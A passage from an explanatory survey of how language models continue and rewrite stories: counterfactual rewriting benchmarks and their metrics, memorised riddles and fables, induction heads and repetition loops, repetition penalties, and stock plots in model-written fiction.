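| Llama 3.1 8B, real-world | 81.6 | 48.8 | 49.9 | 93.2 |

When narratives contradicted general knowledge, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 33 points on the semi-synthetic ones and by 39 on the real-world ones. Step-by-step reasoning recovered only about 6 points.

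The real-world figures probably overstate the problem, because the method treats a shared word as a shared event. One published example mentions a bully's anger at rejection, then lenders who reject applicants with bad credit after a bankruptcy. The intended chain runs from bankruptcy to anger, but a careful reader would find no such link in the text. Chains like this seem especially likely to end up in the conflict group, since the overall link looks implausible. The semi-synthetic narratives are better evidence because the model wrote their sentences to fit together.

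The last column also makes the chain method look better than it is. The prompt required a single chain containing every event, so the model could not answer that two events were unconnected. And because causes always came first in these narratives, listing the events in order of mention would have scored 100%. The backward narratives are much stronger evidence that building a chain helps, because that shortcut fails on them.

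### Changing an event and keeping the old ending

Researchers can also change an early event in a story and check whether the model changes the ending to match. Qin, Bosselut and colleagues (2019) introduced this task, called counterfactual story rewriting, in *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*. They took five-sentence stories from the collection behind the Story Cloze Test. One worker replaced the second sentence with an event that contradicted the original, and another edited the last three sentences only as much as needed to make the story coherent again. The dataset, TimeTravel, contains 29,849 rewritten endings.

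In one story, Alec's daughter wants more blocks, and he buys some with letters on them. In the changed version, he can't afford new blocks. In the human rewrite, he makes the blocks himself, and the rest of the story barely changes. His daughter still makes words with them, and he is still happy about it.

Most of the old ending therefore remains correct, and a model that copies it will be mostly right. Automatic scores reward copying because they count the words that an ending shares with a human rewrite. One of them, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a candidate ending *c* and a human rewrite *r*, a common version of the score is

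$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2\,\mathrm{LCS}(c,r)}{|c|+|r|}$$

where LCS is the length of that sequence and the vertical bars denote the number of words in each text. Alec's old ending has 27 words, the human rewrite has 28, and the longest shared sequence has 22. An exact copy of the old ending scores 44/55, or 0.80, even though it has Alec buying blocks he can't afford. Here is an invented alternative that fits the new story: "Alec borrowed blocks from a neighbour. His daughter built a castle, and Alec was delighted." It scores only 0.23. BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of one to four words, has the same weakness.

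Qin and colleagues found that OpenAI's first GPT model, after fine-tuning on human rewrites, scored 80.1 on BLEU-4, while the human endings scored 65.1. But when people rated from 1 to 3 how well each ending accounted for the changed event, GPT averaged 1.46 and the human endings 2.52. Across 800 endings, BLEU-4 correlated at 0.68 with ratings of how relevant the new plot was to the old one, and at −0.18 with ratings of how well the ending accounted for the change.

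One fine-tuned model, a medium-sized GPT-2, copied the plot and replaced some of the nouns. In the original story, Rob trips over another player in a football match, apologises, and then plays the best game of his life. In the changed version, Rob is learning the guitar instead, and the model wrote that he trips over the guitar during the song, apologises, and plays the best song of his life.

Qin and colleagues were surprised that training on human rewrites did not help models respect the change. The same GPT-2 scored 2.05 on this question before fine-tuning and 1.82 after. But only the fine-tuned version received the old ending as input, so the other version had nothing to copy. The lower score may come from the input as much as from the training. *DTO* (2026), which proposes a new training method for this task, also uses a second dataset in which models predict the ending without seeing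 the original.

### A plane crash and a cheerful ending

Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026), in *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, found the same copying in much newer models. In one TimeTravel story, Kimmy and her classmates land in Paris, look forward to the museums and churches, go shopping and see historical sites. In the altered version, the plane crashes into the ocean and kills everyone on board. The human rewrite ends with Kimmy's parents planning her funeral. A Llama 3.1 8B model that the researchers fine-tuned on human rewrites instead repeated the original ending, including the shopping and Kimmy's excitement.

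The training method makes this error likely. Fine-tuning lowers the average surprisal of the human rewrites, and most of the words in a typical rewrite come from the old ending, so a model can reduce its loss a great deal by learning to copy and only a little more by learning which words to change. The main character survives in most of the dataset's stories, so copying rarely produces anything this absurd.

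Liu and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning, which did not use the human endings. For each changed story, the model wrote 16 endings, and an LLM judge (a language model that scores texts) gave each one a reward. Training made endings with above-average rewards more likely. In the most successful version, the reward depended on how many of the literary scholar Tzvetan Todorov's five plot stages the story contained. The stages are a stable situation, a disruption, someone's recognition of it, an attempt to repair it, and a new stable situation.

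A different judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored each ending from 1 to 3 on whether the story was free of contradictions, its events were connected, and it was as complete as the original. The overall score is the lowest of the three, averaged across stories. Human endings scored 2.88 for freedom from contradiction and 2.81 overall.

| Model | Further training | Free of contradiction | Overall | ROUGE-L |
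|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 2.74 | 2.08 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fine-tuning | 2.32 | 2.26 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | reinforcement learning | 2.79 | 2.55 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 3 8B | none | 2.43 | 1.94 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 3 8B | fine-tuning | 2.40 | 2.32 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3 8B | reinforcement learning | 2.78 | 2.52 | 0.19 |
| Olmo 3 7B | none | 2.76 | 2.22 | 0.32 |
| Olmo 3 7B | fine-tuning | 2.30 | 2.21 | 0.82 |
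| Olmo 3 7B | reinforcement learning | 2.79 | 2.43 | 0.18 |

Fine-tuning gave the highest ROUGE-L scores and the most contradictions in all three models. Reinforcement learning gave the best overall scores. After reinforcement learning, Llama continued Kimmy's story with the discovery of the wreckage on the ocean floor.

Compared with the models before any further training, though, reinforcement learning clearly reduced contradictions only in Qwen. Llama's overall gain came mainly from better-connected events and Olmo's from more complete endings. Gemini's scores for contradictions are also a rough measure, since their correlation with the median ratings of three human annotators was only 0.34, and the annotators agreed with one another even less. One co-author, who didn't know which model had written which ending, preferred reinforcement learning to fine-tuning in 72% of cases, but judged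 only 50 stories for one model.

The very low ROUGE-L scores show that the models trained by reinforcement had largely stopped editing the old ending and were writing new endings instead. This prevents blind copying, but the models also skip half of the original task, which was to work out which parts of the ending should stay the same after the change. For example, Alec's daughter should still be making words with her blocks.

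### Famous plots from memory

A model can also take an ending from its training text. In *Multilingual in Name Only?*, Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 only a title and asked for a 2,000-word story in Urdu, set in Pakistan. For 12 of the titles, another model compared the generated stories with the original stories and scored their plot overlap from 0 to 1.

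Of the four fables tested, GPT-5.1 faithfully retold three, DeepSeek two and Qwen one. All three models scored 1.00 on "The Tortoise and the Hare", which means they reproduced the plot, though not the same words. None of them reproduced "The Fool Donkey", a tale that exists in many versions. Adeeba and colleagues suggest that models memorise a plot when one version dominates the training text, but four fables are too few to test this properly. For five classic Urdu short stories, which are probably rare in the training text, the overlap in plot was close to zero.

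Retelling the fable is a sensible response to its title, so the models made no mistake here. The result shows that models can recall the plot, but not that this memory would override a different story. Showing that would require, for example, a model that still lets the tortoise win after a prompt in which the hare stays awake for the whole race.

### Riddles with the trick removed

Riddles suit this kind of test because they have a definite answer. In a famous one, a boy and his father are in a crash that kills the father, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy, calling him "my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes models that gave this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died instead, or so that it emphasised that the surgeon was a man.

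The paper compares this to the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. People who can reason make similar errors, so an isolated error of this type is weak evidence that a model cannot reason.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) collected 25 classic puzzles and wrote 149 variants with different answers. They tested eleven models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude released between October 2024 and May 2025. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, often repeating the stock solution.

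Scores on altered puzzles can exaggerate how often models give the remembered answer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a similar test, whose writers were told to check that large models still gave the old answer to an edited puzzle, and to try another edit if the models did not. The finished test therefore contains puzzles that some models had already failed.

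In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 30 pairs of riddles. In one original riddle, a person must choose between three rooms, which contain a fire, an assassin, and a lion that hasn't eaten in three years. The lion's room is the safest, because the lion must have starved to death. In the altered version, the first room is empty and the lion hasn't eaten in three days, so the right choice is the empty room.

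Nine models each answered every riddle ten times, without extended reasoning. They averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. A group of 100 adults did better on the altered versions (80.5%) than on the originals (50.5%). The last column of the table gives the share of the original riddles that a model could complete almost word for word from the first 40% of the text.

| Model | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Completed from memory |
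|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |

About 91% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick where none was needed. This is reasonable to some extent, because people who ask riddles usually intend a trick. "Has keys and can open locks. What am I?" sounds like a riddle, but the expected answer, a locksmith or anyone else with keys, is almost too obvious to ask for. Fascendini and colleagues argue that the models should still have checked whether the content called for a trick. The researchers accepted unexpected answers that made logical sense, so strict grading alone does not explain the low scores.

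Memory seems to be part of the cause. The more exactly a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, included a similar task that used famous quotations. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports the same type of error on the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant should switch doors after the host opens a losing one. Several models recommended switching even in an altered version where the contestant should not.

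But a model that has memorised a riddle can still solve an altered version. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised the same share of the originals, yet Gemini solved 86% of the altered versions and Claude only 35%. Gemini looked for a trick in about 3% of the altered riddles and Claude in 78%. The experiment can't explain this difference because it recorded only the answers and one-sentence explanations.

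## Repeated patterns, and settings that discourage repetition

A model may know a riddle or a fable from its training text, but a story can also set up its own pattern, which a reader picks up within a page. For example, a refrain may return word for word, or three brothers may try the same task in turn. A cumulative tale such as "The House That Jack Built" repeats everything so far and adds a line each time. In these stories, repeating an earlier sentence is often the right way to continue the plot.

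A refrain only requires a model to copy exact words, but the three brothers' attempts require it to keep the structure of the episode while changing the words. A cumulative tale requires both. In the brothers' story, the model also has to stop repeating at the right moment, because the third brother usually succeeds where the others failed.

### How a model copies a refrain

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain the copying by a type of attention head that they call an induction head. It works together with another head in an earlier layer. Suppose a story reads "The eldest brother pushed, and the gate stayed shut. The second brother pushed, and the gate". The two heads help to supply the next words as follows:

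1. The earlier head adds to each token's activations a record of the token before it. The activations at "stayed" therefore include the information that "gate" came just before.
2. When the model reaches "gate" in the second sentence, the induction head compares that word with all these records and finds a match at "stayed".
3. The induction head raises the score of "stayed", the number from which the model computes that word's probability.
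4. Once the software has added "stayed" to the text, the same steps raise the score of "shut".

Olsson and colleagues write the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. It works for any two tokens, and they identified induction heads by testing whether attention heads could continue repeated strings of random tokens. This kind of copying therefore doesn't depend on which phrases are common in the training text.

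In small models made only of attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all the benefit the models got from earlier text. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence that these heads produce most of that benefit. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar ablation on artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

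Models are better at this kind of copying than people are. Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, found that GPT-2 and human readers made similar predictions the first time they read a passage, but not when it was repeated. According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), language models can recall specific words from many pages earlier, which people cannot reliably do. A refrain from the first chapter of a story may therefore be easier for a model to reproduce exactly than for a human reader.

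### Carrying on a pattern in new words

Literal copying does not help a model continue "Hop, skip, hop. Drip, drop, drip. Click, clack," because "clack" has not appeared before. The model has to detect that the third word of each group repeats the first.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages in how Llama 3 70B handles abstract patterns. In this example, attention heads in early layers would represent "click" and "clack" as the first and second items of a group. Heads in the middle layers would predict that the first item comes next, and heads in later layers would look up which word that was.

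Olsson and colleagues also found an induction head that could match categories as well as exact tokens. They gave a 13-billion-parameter model lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3". Each line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, and the number stood for the type of pairing. When the model had to predict the number, about 65% of this head's attention went to earlier lines with the same type of pairing.

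Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish attention heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or names as units of meaning. When they ablated 32 of the token-copying heads in Llama 2 7B and asked it to repeat a literary sentence, it paraphrased instead. The phrase "not without pleasure" disappeared, and "in many cases" became "many times". A story's refrain, paraphrased this way, would keep its meaning but lose the exact wording that makes it a refrain. Ablating the heads that copy units of meaning harmed translation and synonym matching but left exact copying intact. The separation was less clear in one of the four models, Pythia 6.9B.

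None of these mechanisms determines when a pattern should end. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models on simple tasks, such as counting letters, in which the answers to the worked examples were all the same or followed a sequence such as 1, 2, 3. The correct answer to the last question broke the pattern. OLMo 3 7B tended to continue the pattern anyway, and its accuracy on letter counting stayed near 0% throughout pretraining. OLMo 3 32B answered correctly more often, but it could suddenly lose this ability as training went on.

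The same problem arises in the story when the youngest brother tries the gate. After "The youngest brother pushed, and the gate", an induction head would favour "stayed", while folk-tale convention favours "swung open". Either continuation could come from a shortcut, the first by repeating the last two episodes and the second by following a stock plot. If the youngest brother was given the key in an earlier scene, the story itself supports "swung open".

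### When copying becomes a loop

Older models often repeated themselves until the software stopped them. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web passages for up to 200 tokens. When the software always chose the most likely token, 73.66% of the continuations ended with a phrase repeated at least three times, compared with 0.28% of texts written by people. In one example, the model kept repeating the name of a Mexican university while continuing a news report about English-speaking unicorns.

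*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that the probability of a phrase rose each time it recurred, for most phrases and even for random ones. A single earlier occurrence of a sentence made its repetition more probable in over 90% of cases.

This tendency comes from ordinary prose, which repeats words so often that predicting a repeat is usually right. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) examined 300 repeated word pairs in Wikipedia text. Almost half served a grammatical purpose, about a quarter were related to the topic, and the rest were set phrases such as "pair of".

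Repetition depended as much on the rule for choosing words as on the model. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total and picks one at random. With that total set to 95%, the same GPT-2 ended in a loop 0.36% of the time.

Loops have become less common but still occur. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes repetition as a fallback that models use when they are uncertain about what comes next, and that smaller models use more. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models, fell into a loop while answering a request in the programming tool Cursor.

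In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.5 9B got stuck in a loop where it repeatedly generated the same question, whether to mention that it could write something, followed each time by the answer no. Only the thing to be written changed, first stories and poems, then "dragon", "phoenix" and "unicorn", and eventually more than 370 concepts. The output resembles a cumulative tale that never ends, and it shows that a loop can be hard to notice when some of its words keep changing.

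Base models loop easily if the software prevents them from stopping. Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, gave three of them a one-sentence premise, such as a town with two clocks, and blocked the token that ends a text. Within a few hundred tokens, the models fell into literal loops or drifted into material such as website footers and exam keys. This is a harsh test, since a model that could end the story might have done so instead of looping or drifting.

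### When the instruction is to break the pattern

An explicit instruction to break a pattern is a clearer test than a story because it determines the right continuation. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Two of the winning tasks are relevant to repetition.

Pattern Match Suppression tests whether a model can break a repeated pattern when instructed to. The prompt contains an instruction to write six symbols that alternate between A and B but end unexpectedly, followed by the first five symbols (A, B, A, B, A). The right answer is another A. Most of the larger models scored 0%, whereas guessing between the two letters would score 50%, so they must have recognised the pattern and continued it. The smallest models did slightly better, perhaps because they were worse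 at recognising the pattern. GPT-4 and some instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 also scored above 0%, but still poorly. McKenzie and colleagues concede that "unexpectedly" is vague, but human checkers agreed with the intended answer for every example in the sample they saw.

Memo Trap tests whether a model follows an instruction or repeats a phrase remembered from training. One prompt asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". A model fails if it gives "fonder" a higher probability than "heavy". In most model families, accuracy fell steadily as the models grew, and GPT-4 did worse than every version of GPT-3. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model could in principle continue with "fonder" and still end a longer sentence with "heavy".

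*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) ran both tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters. It also tested prompts that included a solved example, with or without step-by-step reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task and prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern, instruction only | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
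| Pattern, a random example each time | 2.7 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 24.4 |
| Pattern, one fixed example | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pattern, the fixed example with reasoning | 1.8 | 87.1 | 42.0 | 52.2 |
| Quote, instruction only | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Quote, a random example each time | 55.9 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 57.8 |
| Quote, one fixed example | 55.1 | 53.1 | 69.7 | 65.9 |
| Quote, the fixed example with reasoning | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |

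Increasing model size alone did not improve scores on the pattern task, and neither did adding a fixed example without reasoning. Adding reasoning to that example raised the largest model's score from 0.2% to 52.2%, which suggests that the model could follow the instruction but did not do so when it had to answer immediately. The two conditions are not fully comparable, because in the reasoning condition the models had to write out an answer instead of choosing between two options. This difference probably explains why the smallest model scored so low.

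Models trained to reason seem to do better, though not always. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on these tasks with different amounts of reasoning. Longer reasoning helped Claude break the letter pattern. On the altered quotes, it helped both OpenAI models, but Claude's accuracy dropped with extended reasoning. All three models date from 2025, so these results may understate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

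An instruction can also fail to override a pattern that the model itself produced. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models working as agents, which carry out tasks by calling other software. When a call failed, the models often repeated it. Telling them not to repeat the call barely changed the probability that they would, but a ban built into the sampling software reduced repetition.

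### The repetition penalty

Software can also discourage repetition without banning it. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, introduced a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of every token that the model has already generated. If *xᵢ* is the score of token *i*, its probability becomes

$$p_i=\frac{\exp\big(x_i/(T\cdot I_i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(x_j/(T\cdot I_j)\big)},\qquad I_i=\begin{cases}\theta & \text{if } i \text{ is in } g\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

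where *g* is the list of tokens generated so far and θ is the strength of the penalty. *T* is the temperature, which makes the choice more random as it rises. Keskar and colleagues recommend a θ of about 1.2, with software that always takes the likeliest token.

Suppose the next word of a refrain has a score of 5.0 and a new word has a score of 4.4, with no other words possible and a temperature of 1.

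| Word | Score | Probability | Score with a penalty of 1.2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refrain word | 5.0 | 65% | 5.0 ÷ 1.2 = 4.17 | 44% |
| new word | 4.4 | 35% | 4.40 | 56% |

The penalty makes software that picks the most likely word choose the new word every time instead of continuing the refrain. The model still gives the refrain word the higher score, so a reader who saw only the output might wrongly think that the model had scored the new word higher.

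Settings that discourage repetition do more damage to longer refrains. If the same odds applied to each word of a five-word refrain and the software sampled each word, such a setting would cut the chance of getting the whole refrain right from about 11% to under 2%.

The size of the effect also depends on how high the scores are overall, even though only the differences between them determine the model's original probabilities. Adding 10 to every score leaves those probabilities unchanged, but the penalty now lowers the refrain word from 15.0 to 12.5, and its probability drops to 13%. A setting that is harmless with one model can therefore ruin a refrain with another. If a repeated word has a negative score, the penalty makes it more likely, because dividing −5.0 by 1.2 raises it to −4.17.

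This formula penalizes a word equally whether it has appeared once or fifty times. Ono Filho used a graded version, which divides a token's probability by 1.15 for each time it occurred in the last 512 tokens. After three occurrences, a refrain word's probability is divided by about 1.5, and the model can still choose the word if it was a confident prediction. After 30 occurrences, the divisor is about 66, enough to stop most loops. But the penalty also applies to the hero's name, whose probability is divided by about four after ten mentions.

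A penalty with a limited window can also miss repetition altogether. In some of Ono Filho's runs, the software inserted one of four stock openings, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name," every 150 to 300 tokens, in a fixed order. Each opening returned after at least 600 tokens. By then, the text that had followed it last time was outside the penalty's window, and the models usually repeated it. Between 65% and 80% of the passages examined after such insertions were mostly word-for-word replay. A novelist using a model might run into the same problem by starting every chapter with the same line.

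A model may still avoid repetition with the penalty turned off, because developers can train it to. *HAPO* (2025), which describes a method for shortening models' reasoning, tried a reward that fell as the share of a response's tokens in repeated three-token sequences rose. Accuracy on three maths tests dropped by roughly 5% to 9%. Most three-token sequences in a cumulative tale are repeats, so this reward would penalise the correct continuation. The experiment didn't involve fiction, though, and it isn't evidence that writing assistants have learned to avoid repetition.

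### Do models prefer novelty to a story's pattern?

Nobody has shown that language models generally prefer novelty to an established story pattern. There seem to be no controlled studies that give models a story with a refrain, a three-part plot or a recurring motif and measure whether they continue it. LLM judges may favor odd prose, but that concerns how they score finished texts, not how models continue a story with an established pattern.

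The closest work on folk tales is about recognizing motifs. *Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights* (2026) had models decide whether a sentence contained a motif, such as a mermaid. *Large language models for folktale type automation based on motifs* (2025) did much the same with versions of Cinderella. A model that can recognize a motif in a finished tale may still drop it when writing the next scene.

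Studies of poetry are evidence against the idea that language models generally avoid repetition. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024) found that poems by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much more uniform than poems by people. Both models tended to write rhymed four-line stanzas in a regular metre, sometimes even when the prompt asked for something else. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), models reused a small set of line endings within a poem, while human poets varied theirs more. But these results don't show that a model would keep a story's refrain, because a model that writes rhymed stanzas when asked for another form is repeating its own default form instead of following the pattern it was given.

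## Stock plots and novel-sounding prose

A default form can shape a whole story as well as a poem. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) present a story by Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as typical of a current model. Asked only to write a story, the model wrote about Elias, who has kept a lighthouse for forty years and is "a man composed of salt, solitude, and the rhythmic ticking of gears". His lamp holds a captured nebula, "a swirling, violet bruise of light". A lighthouse keeper named Elias is about the most predictable hero such a model can choose, but the lamp will be unfamiliar to most readers.

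A model's plot can be too typical while its phrasing is too odd, because the two are largely separate choices. A few words determine who the story is about and what happens, and hundreds of others determine how it sounds. The odd phrasing may also be routine for the model, if training has taught it to often compare light to bruises.

### A hundred directions to the station

In Kafka's very short story "Give It Up", a man hurrying to the station in an unfamiliar town asks a policeman the way. The policeman smiles and asks, "From me you want to know the way?" Then he tells the man to give it up and abruptly turns away. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the story without this ending and had it write 100 continuations, none of which resembled Kafka's. The policeman tells the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mention a bakery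 as a landmark.

Stories can be similar to one another and still each be coherent. Policemen do give directions, and nothing in the opening rules that out, although the strange question hints at something else. Someone who read only one of these continuations would find little wrong with it.

To measure the sameness, Xu and colleagues devised the Sui Generis score, which estimates how unusual each event in a story is for a given model:

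1. They cut the story into segments of 50 words, or 30 words for plot summaries.
2. At the end of each segment, the model writes 20 new continuations from that point.
3. GPT-4 decides whether each continuation contains an event like the one in a later segment of the original, ignoring names and small details.
4. The share of continuations that do is the echo rate, *p*ᵢⱼ, for segment *i* when the model has read as far as segment *j*.

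The score of segment *i* is a weighted average over all the earlier stopping points:

$$SG_i=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^j\,(-\ln p_{i,j})}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^j}$$

Each term −ln *p* is the surprisal of an event rather than a word. Xu and colleagues set λ to 0.9, so an echo counts for more when the model has read less of the story. Suppose 2 of 20 continuations echo the third segment when the model has read only the first segment, and 10 of 20 do when it has read the first two. The score is then (0.9 × 2.30 + 0.81 × 0.69) ÷ 1.71, or about 1.5.

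The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the score needs a substitute value when no continuation echoes an event. The highest score in the published examples is 13.82, the natural logarithm of a million, which implies that the researchers replaced zero with one in a million. An event that one continuation in twenty echoes at every stopping point scores 3.00. With only 20 continuations, chance can decide whether there is one echo or none, and that difference changes the score by almost 11 points.

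The human stories were 50 from a Reddit writing forum and 50 plot summaries of television episodes. They scored much higher than stories that GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 70B wrote from the same prompts. Some of this gap comes from the method, because each model's stories were scored against continuations by the same model. Xu and colleagues checked this by scoring LLaMA-3's stories against continuations by GPT-4. The scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit stories, compared with a gap of more than 6 points between LLaMA-3 and people. The two models therefore seem to use largely the same plots. Xu and colleagues did not have many people continue the same opening, and people might also send Kafka's narrator to the left quite often.

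The score partly reflects how surprising readers find a story. Four people rated how surprising they found 159 segments of LLaMA-3's stories, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the scores. The score also depends much less on wording than perplexity does. When LLaMA-3 paraphrased ten human stories without changing their events, perplexity fell by 15% and the Sui Generis score by 4%. A story's events can therefore be more or less surprising than its wording.

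Model stories also tended to lose their surprise quickly. They averaged 7.8% to 11.3% on a measure of how sharply the score falls right after a peak, compared with 0.4% to 3.7% for human stories. Xu and colleagues connect this with hasty endings that leave the suspense unresolved, a fault that appears within single stories as well as across them. The literary scholar Julian Schröter makes a related complaint about newer models in LMU's *Buchmarkt* (2026), an interview with his university in Munich. His expert impression, rather than a measurement, is that as of mid-2026 they are surprisingly bad at suspense, which needs an event that nobody expects but that later seems almost necessary.

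### Where Elias comes from

Hamilton and Mimno collected 20,000 stories from four small models: GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained to reason, and the Gemini model that wrote about the nebula. They used five wordings of a bare request, such as "Tell me a story". Of the stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same eleven words. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%, and Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

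People do not write like this. The table gives uses per million words in the generated stories, in 2,700 contemporary novels, and in the stories used to post-train OLMo 3, whose training data are public.

| Word | Generated stories | Novels | OLMo 3 post-training stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 10.1 |

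A model that reproduced the frequencies of published fiction would hardly ever mention Elias. The web text used for pretraining does not explain the name either, because the eleven words are about as rare there as in the novels. Post-training stories contain the names more often, but only about 4% contain any of the eleven words. The share rises through the stages of training, from 3.0% in the examples that the model learns to imitate to 8.0% in the preference data, where it learns from pairs of answers ranked by quality, and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning.

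A small preference can have a large effect. In the standard mathematical account of preference training, the ideal outcome gives a story *y* the probability

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the model before this stage, *r* is the reward that stands for the preference, and β sets how closely the new model must stay to the old one. If two stories were equally likely before training and one earns 0.3 more reward, a β of 0.1 makes it *e*³, or about 20, times as likely as the other. (The numbers are invented.) A slightly favoured detail can therefore take over a model's stories without ever having been common in the data.

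This explains how Elias could spread, but not why anyone would prefer him. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, but leave this idea to future work. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction or contain crude jokes, whereas a lonely lighthouse keeper is inoffensive. Their count also covers only the accepted answer in each preference pair, but preference training depends on the contrast between the accepted and rejected answers. If Elias is just as common in the rejected answers, the data would not train the model to favour him.

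The bare requests probably make the problem look worse than it is for writers who supply a setting and cast, although Hamilton and Mimno saw similar behaviour with more complex prompts. A repetition penalty would not help, because it acts on words within a single text and the name Elias recurs across separate texts.

### The same premise, written by people and by models

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) gave models much more information to work from. Gemini 2.5 Flash read 10,272 published short stories by humans and inferred a writing prompt from each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then wrote stories from those prompts. Including the originals, there were about 61,600 stories, averaging about 4,750 words each.

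GPT-5.1 compared a sample of the stories and proposed 304 questions about them, such as how often the narrative jumps in time. Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions for every story, and its answers agreed closely with people's on a sample of 240. These are some of the differences.

| Feature | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
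| Protagonist's choices drive the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| Resolution through inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 59% | 38% |
| Emotion conveyed through bodily sensations | 38% | 81% |
| Emotion named directly | 29% | 8% |
| Imagery of smell | 57% | 82% |

The models tend to describe a tightening chest and cold sweat where a person might write that a character felt afraid. Russell and colleagues also found tighter causal chains and fewer loose ends in the AI stories. By those measures, a stock plot may be more coherent than a human one.

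Some of the tidiness may come from the prompts. A summary of a story leaves out most of its subplots, and a model that writes from the summary has to invent its own. The human authors never worked from a summary, and an editor had already approved their stories.

A classifier that used only the 257 questions unrelated to style still distinguished human stories from AI ones, with a score of 93.2% averaged over the two classes. Russell and colleagues also had Gemini rewrite clichés, purple prose and other typical faults in 278 of its own stories, to see whether polishing the prose would hide the difference. The classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. Removing odd phrasing therefore leaves the plot habits in place, which is consistent with phrasing and plot being separate problems.

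They also report that human stories are rarer, with a mean rarity percentile of 0.71 against 0.49 for AI stories. Rarity means distance from the 25 most similar stories in the collection. Because five-sixths of the collection is by AI, any group that differed from the AI stories would look rare. The spread within each source is a better comparison because it does not depend on how many stories the other sources contributed. By that measure the difference is real but more modest, with the human stories lying about a fifth farther from their own average than a typical model's did.

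### Phrases that are new but do not fit

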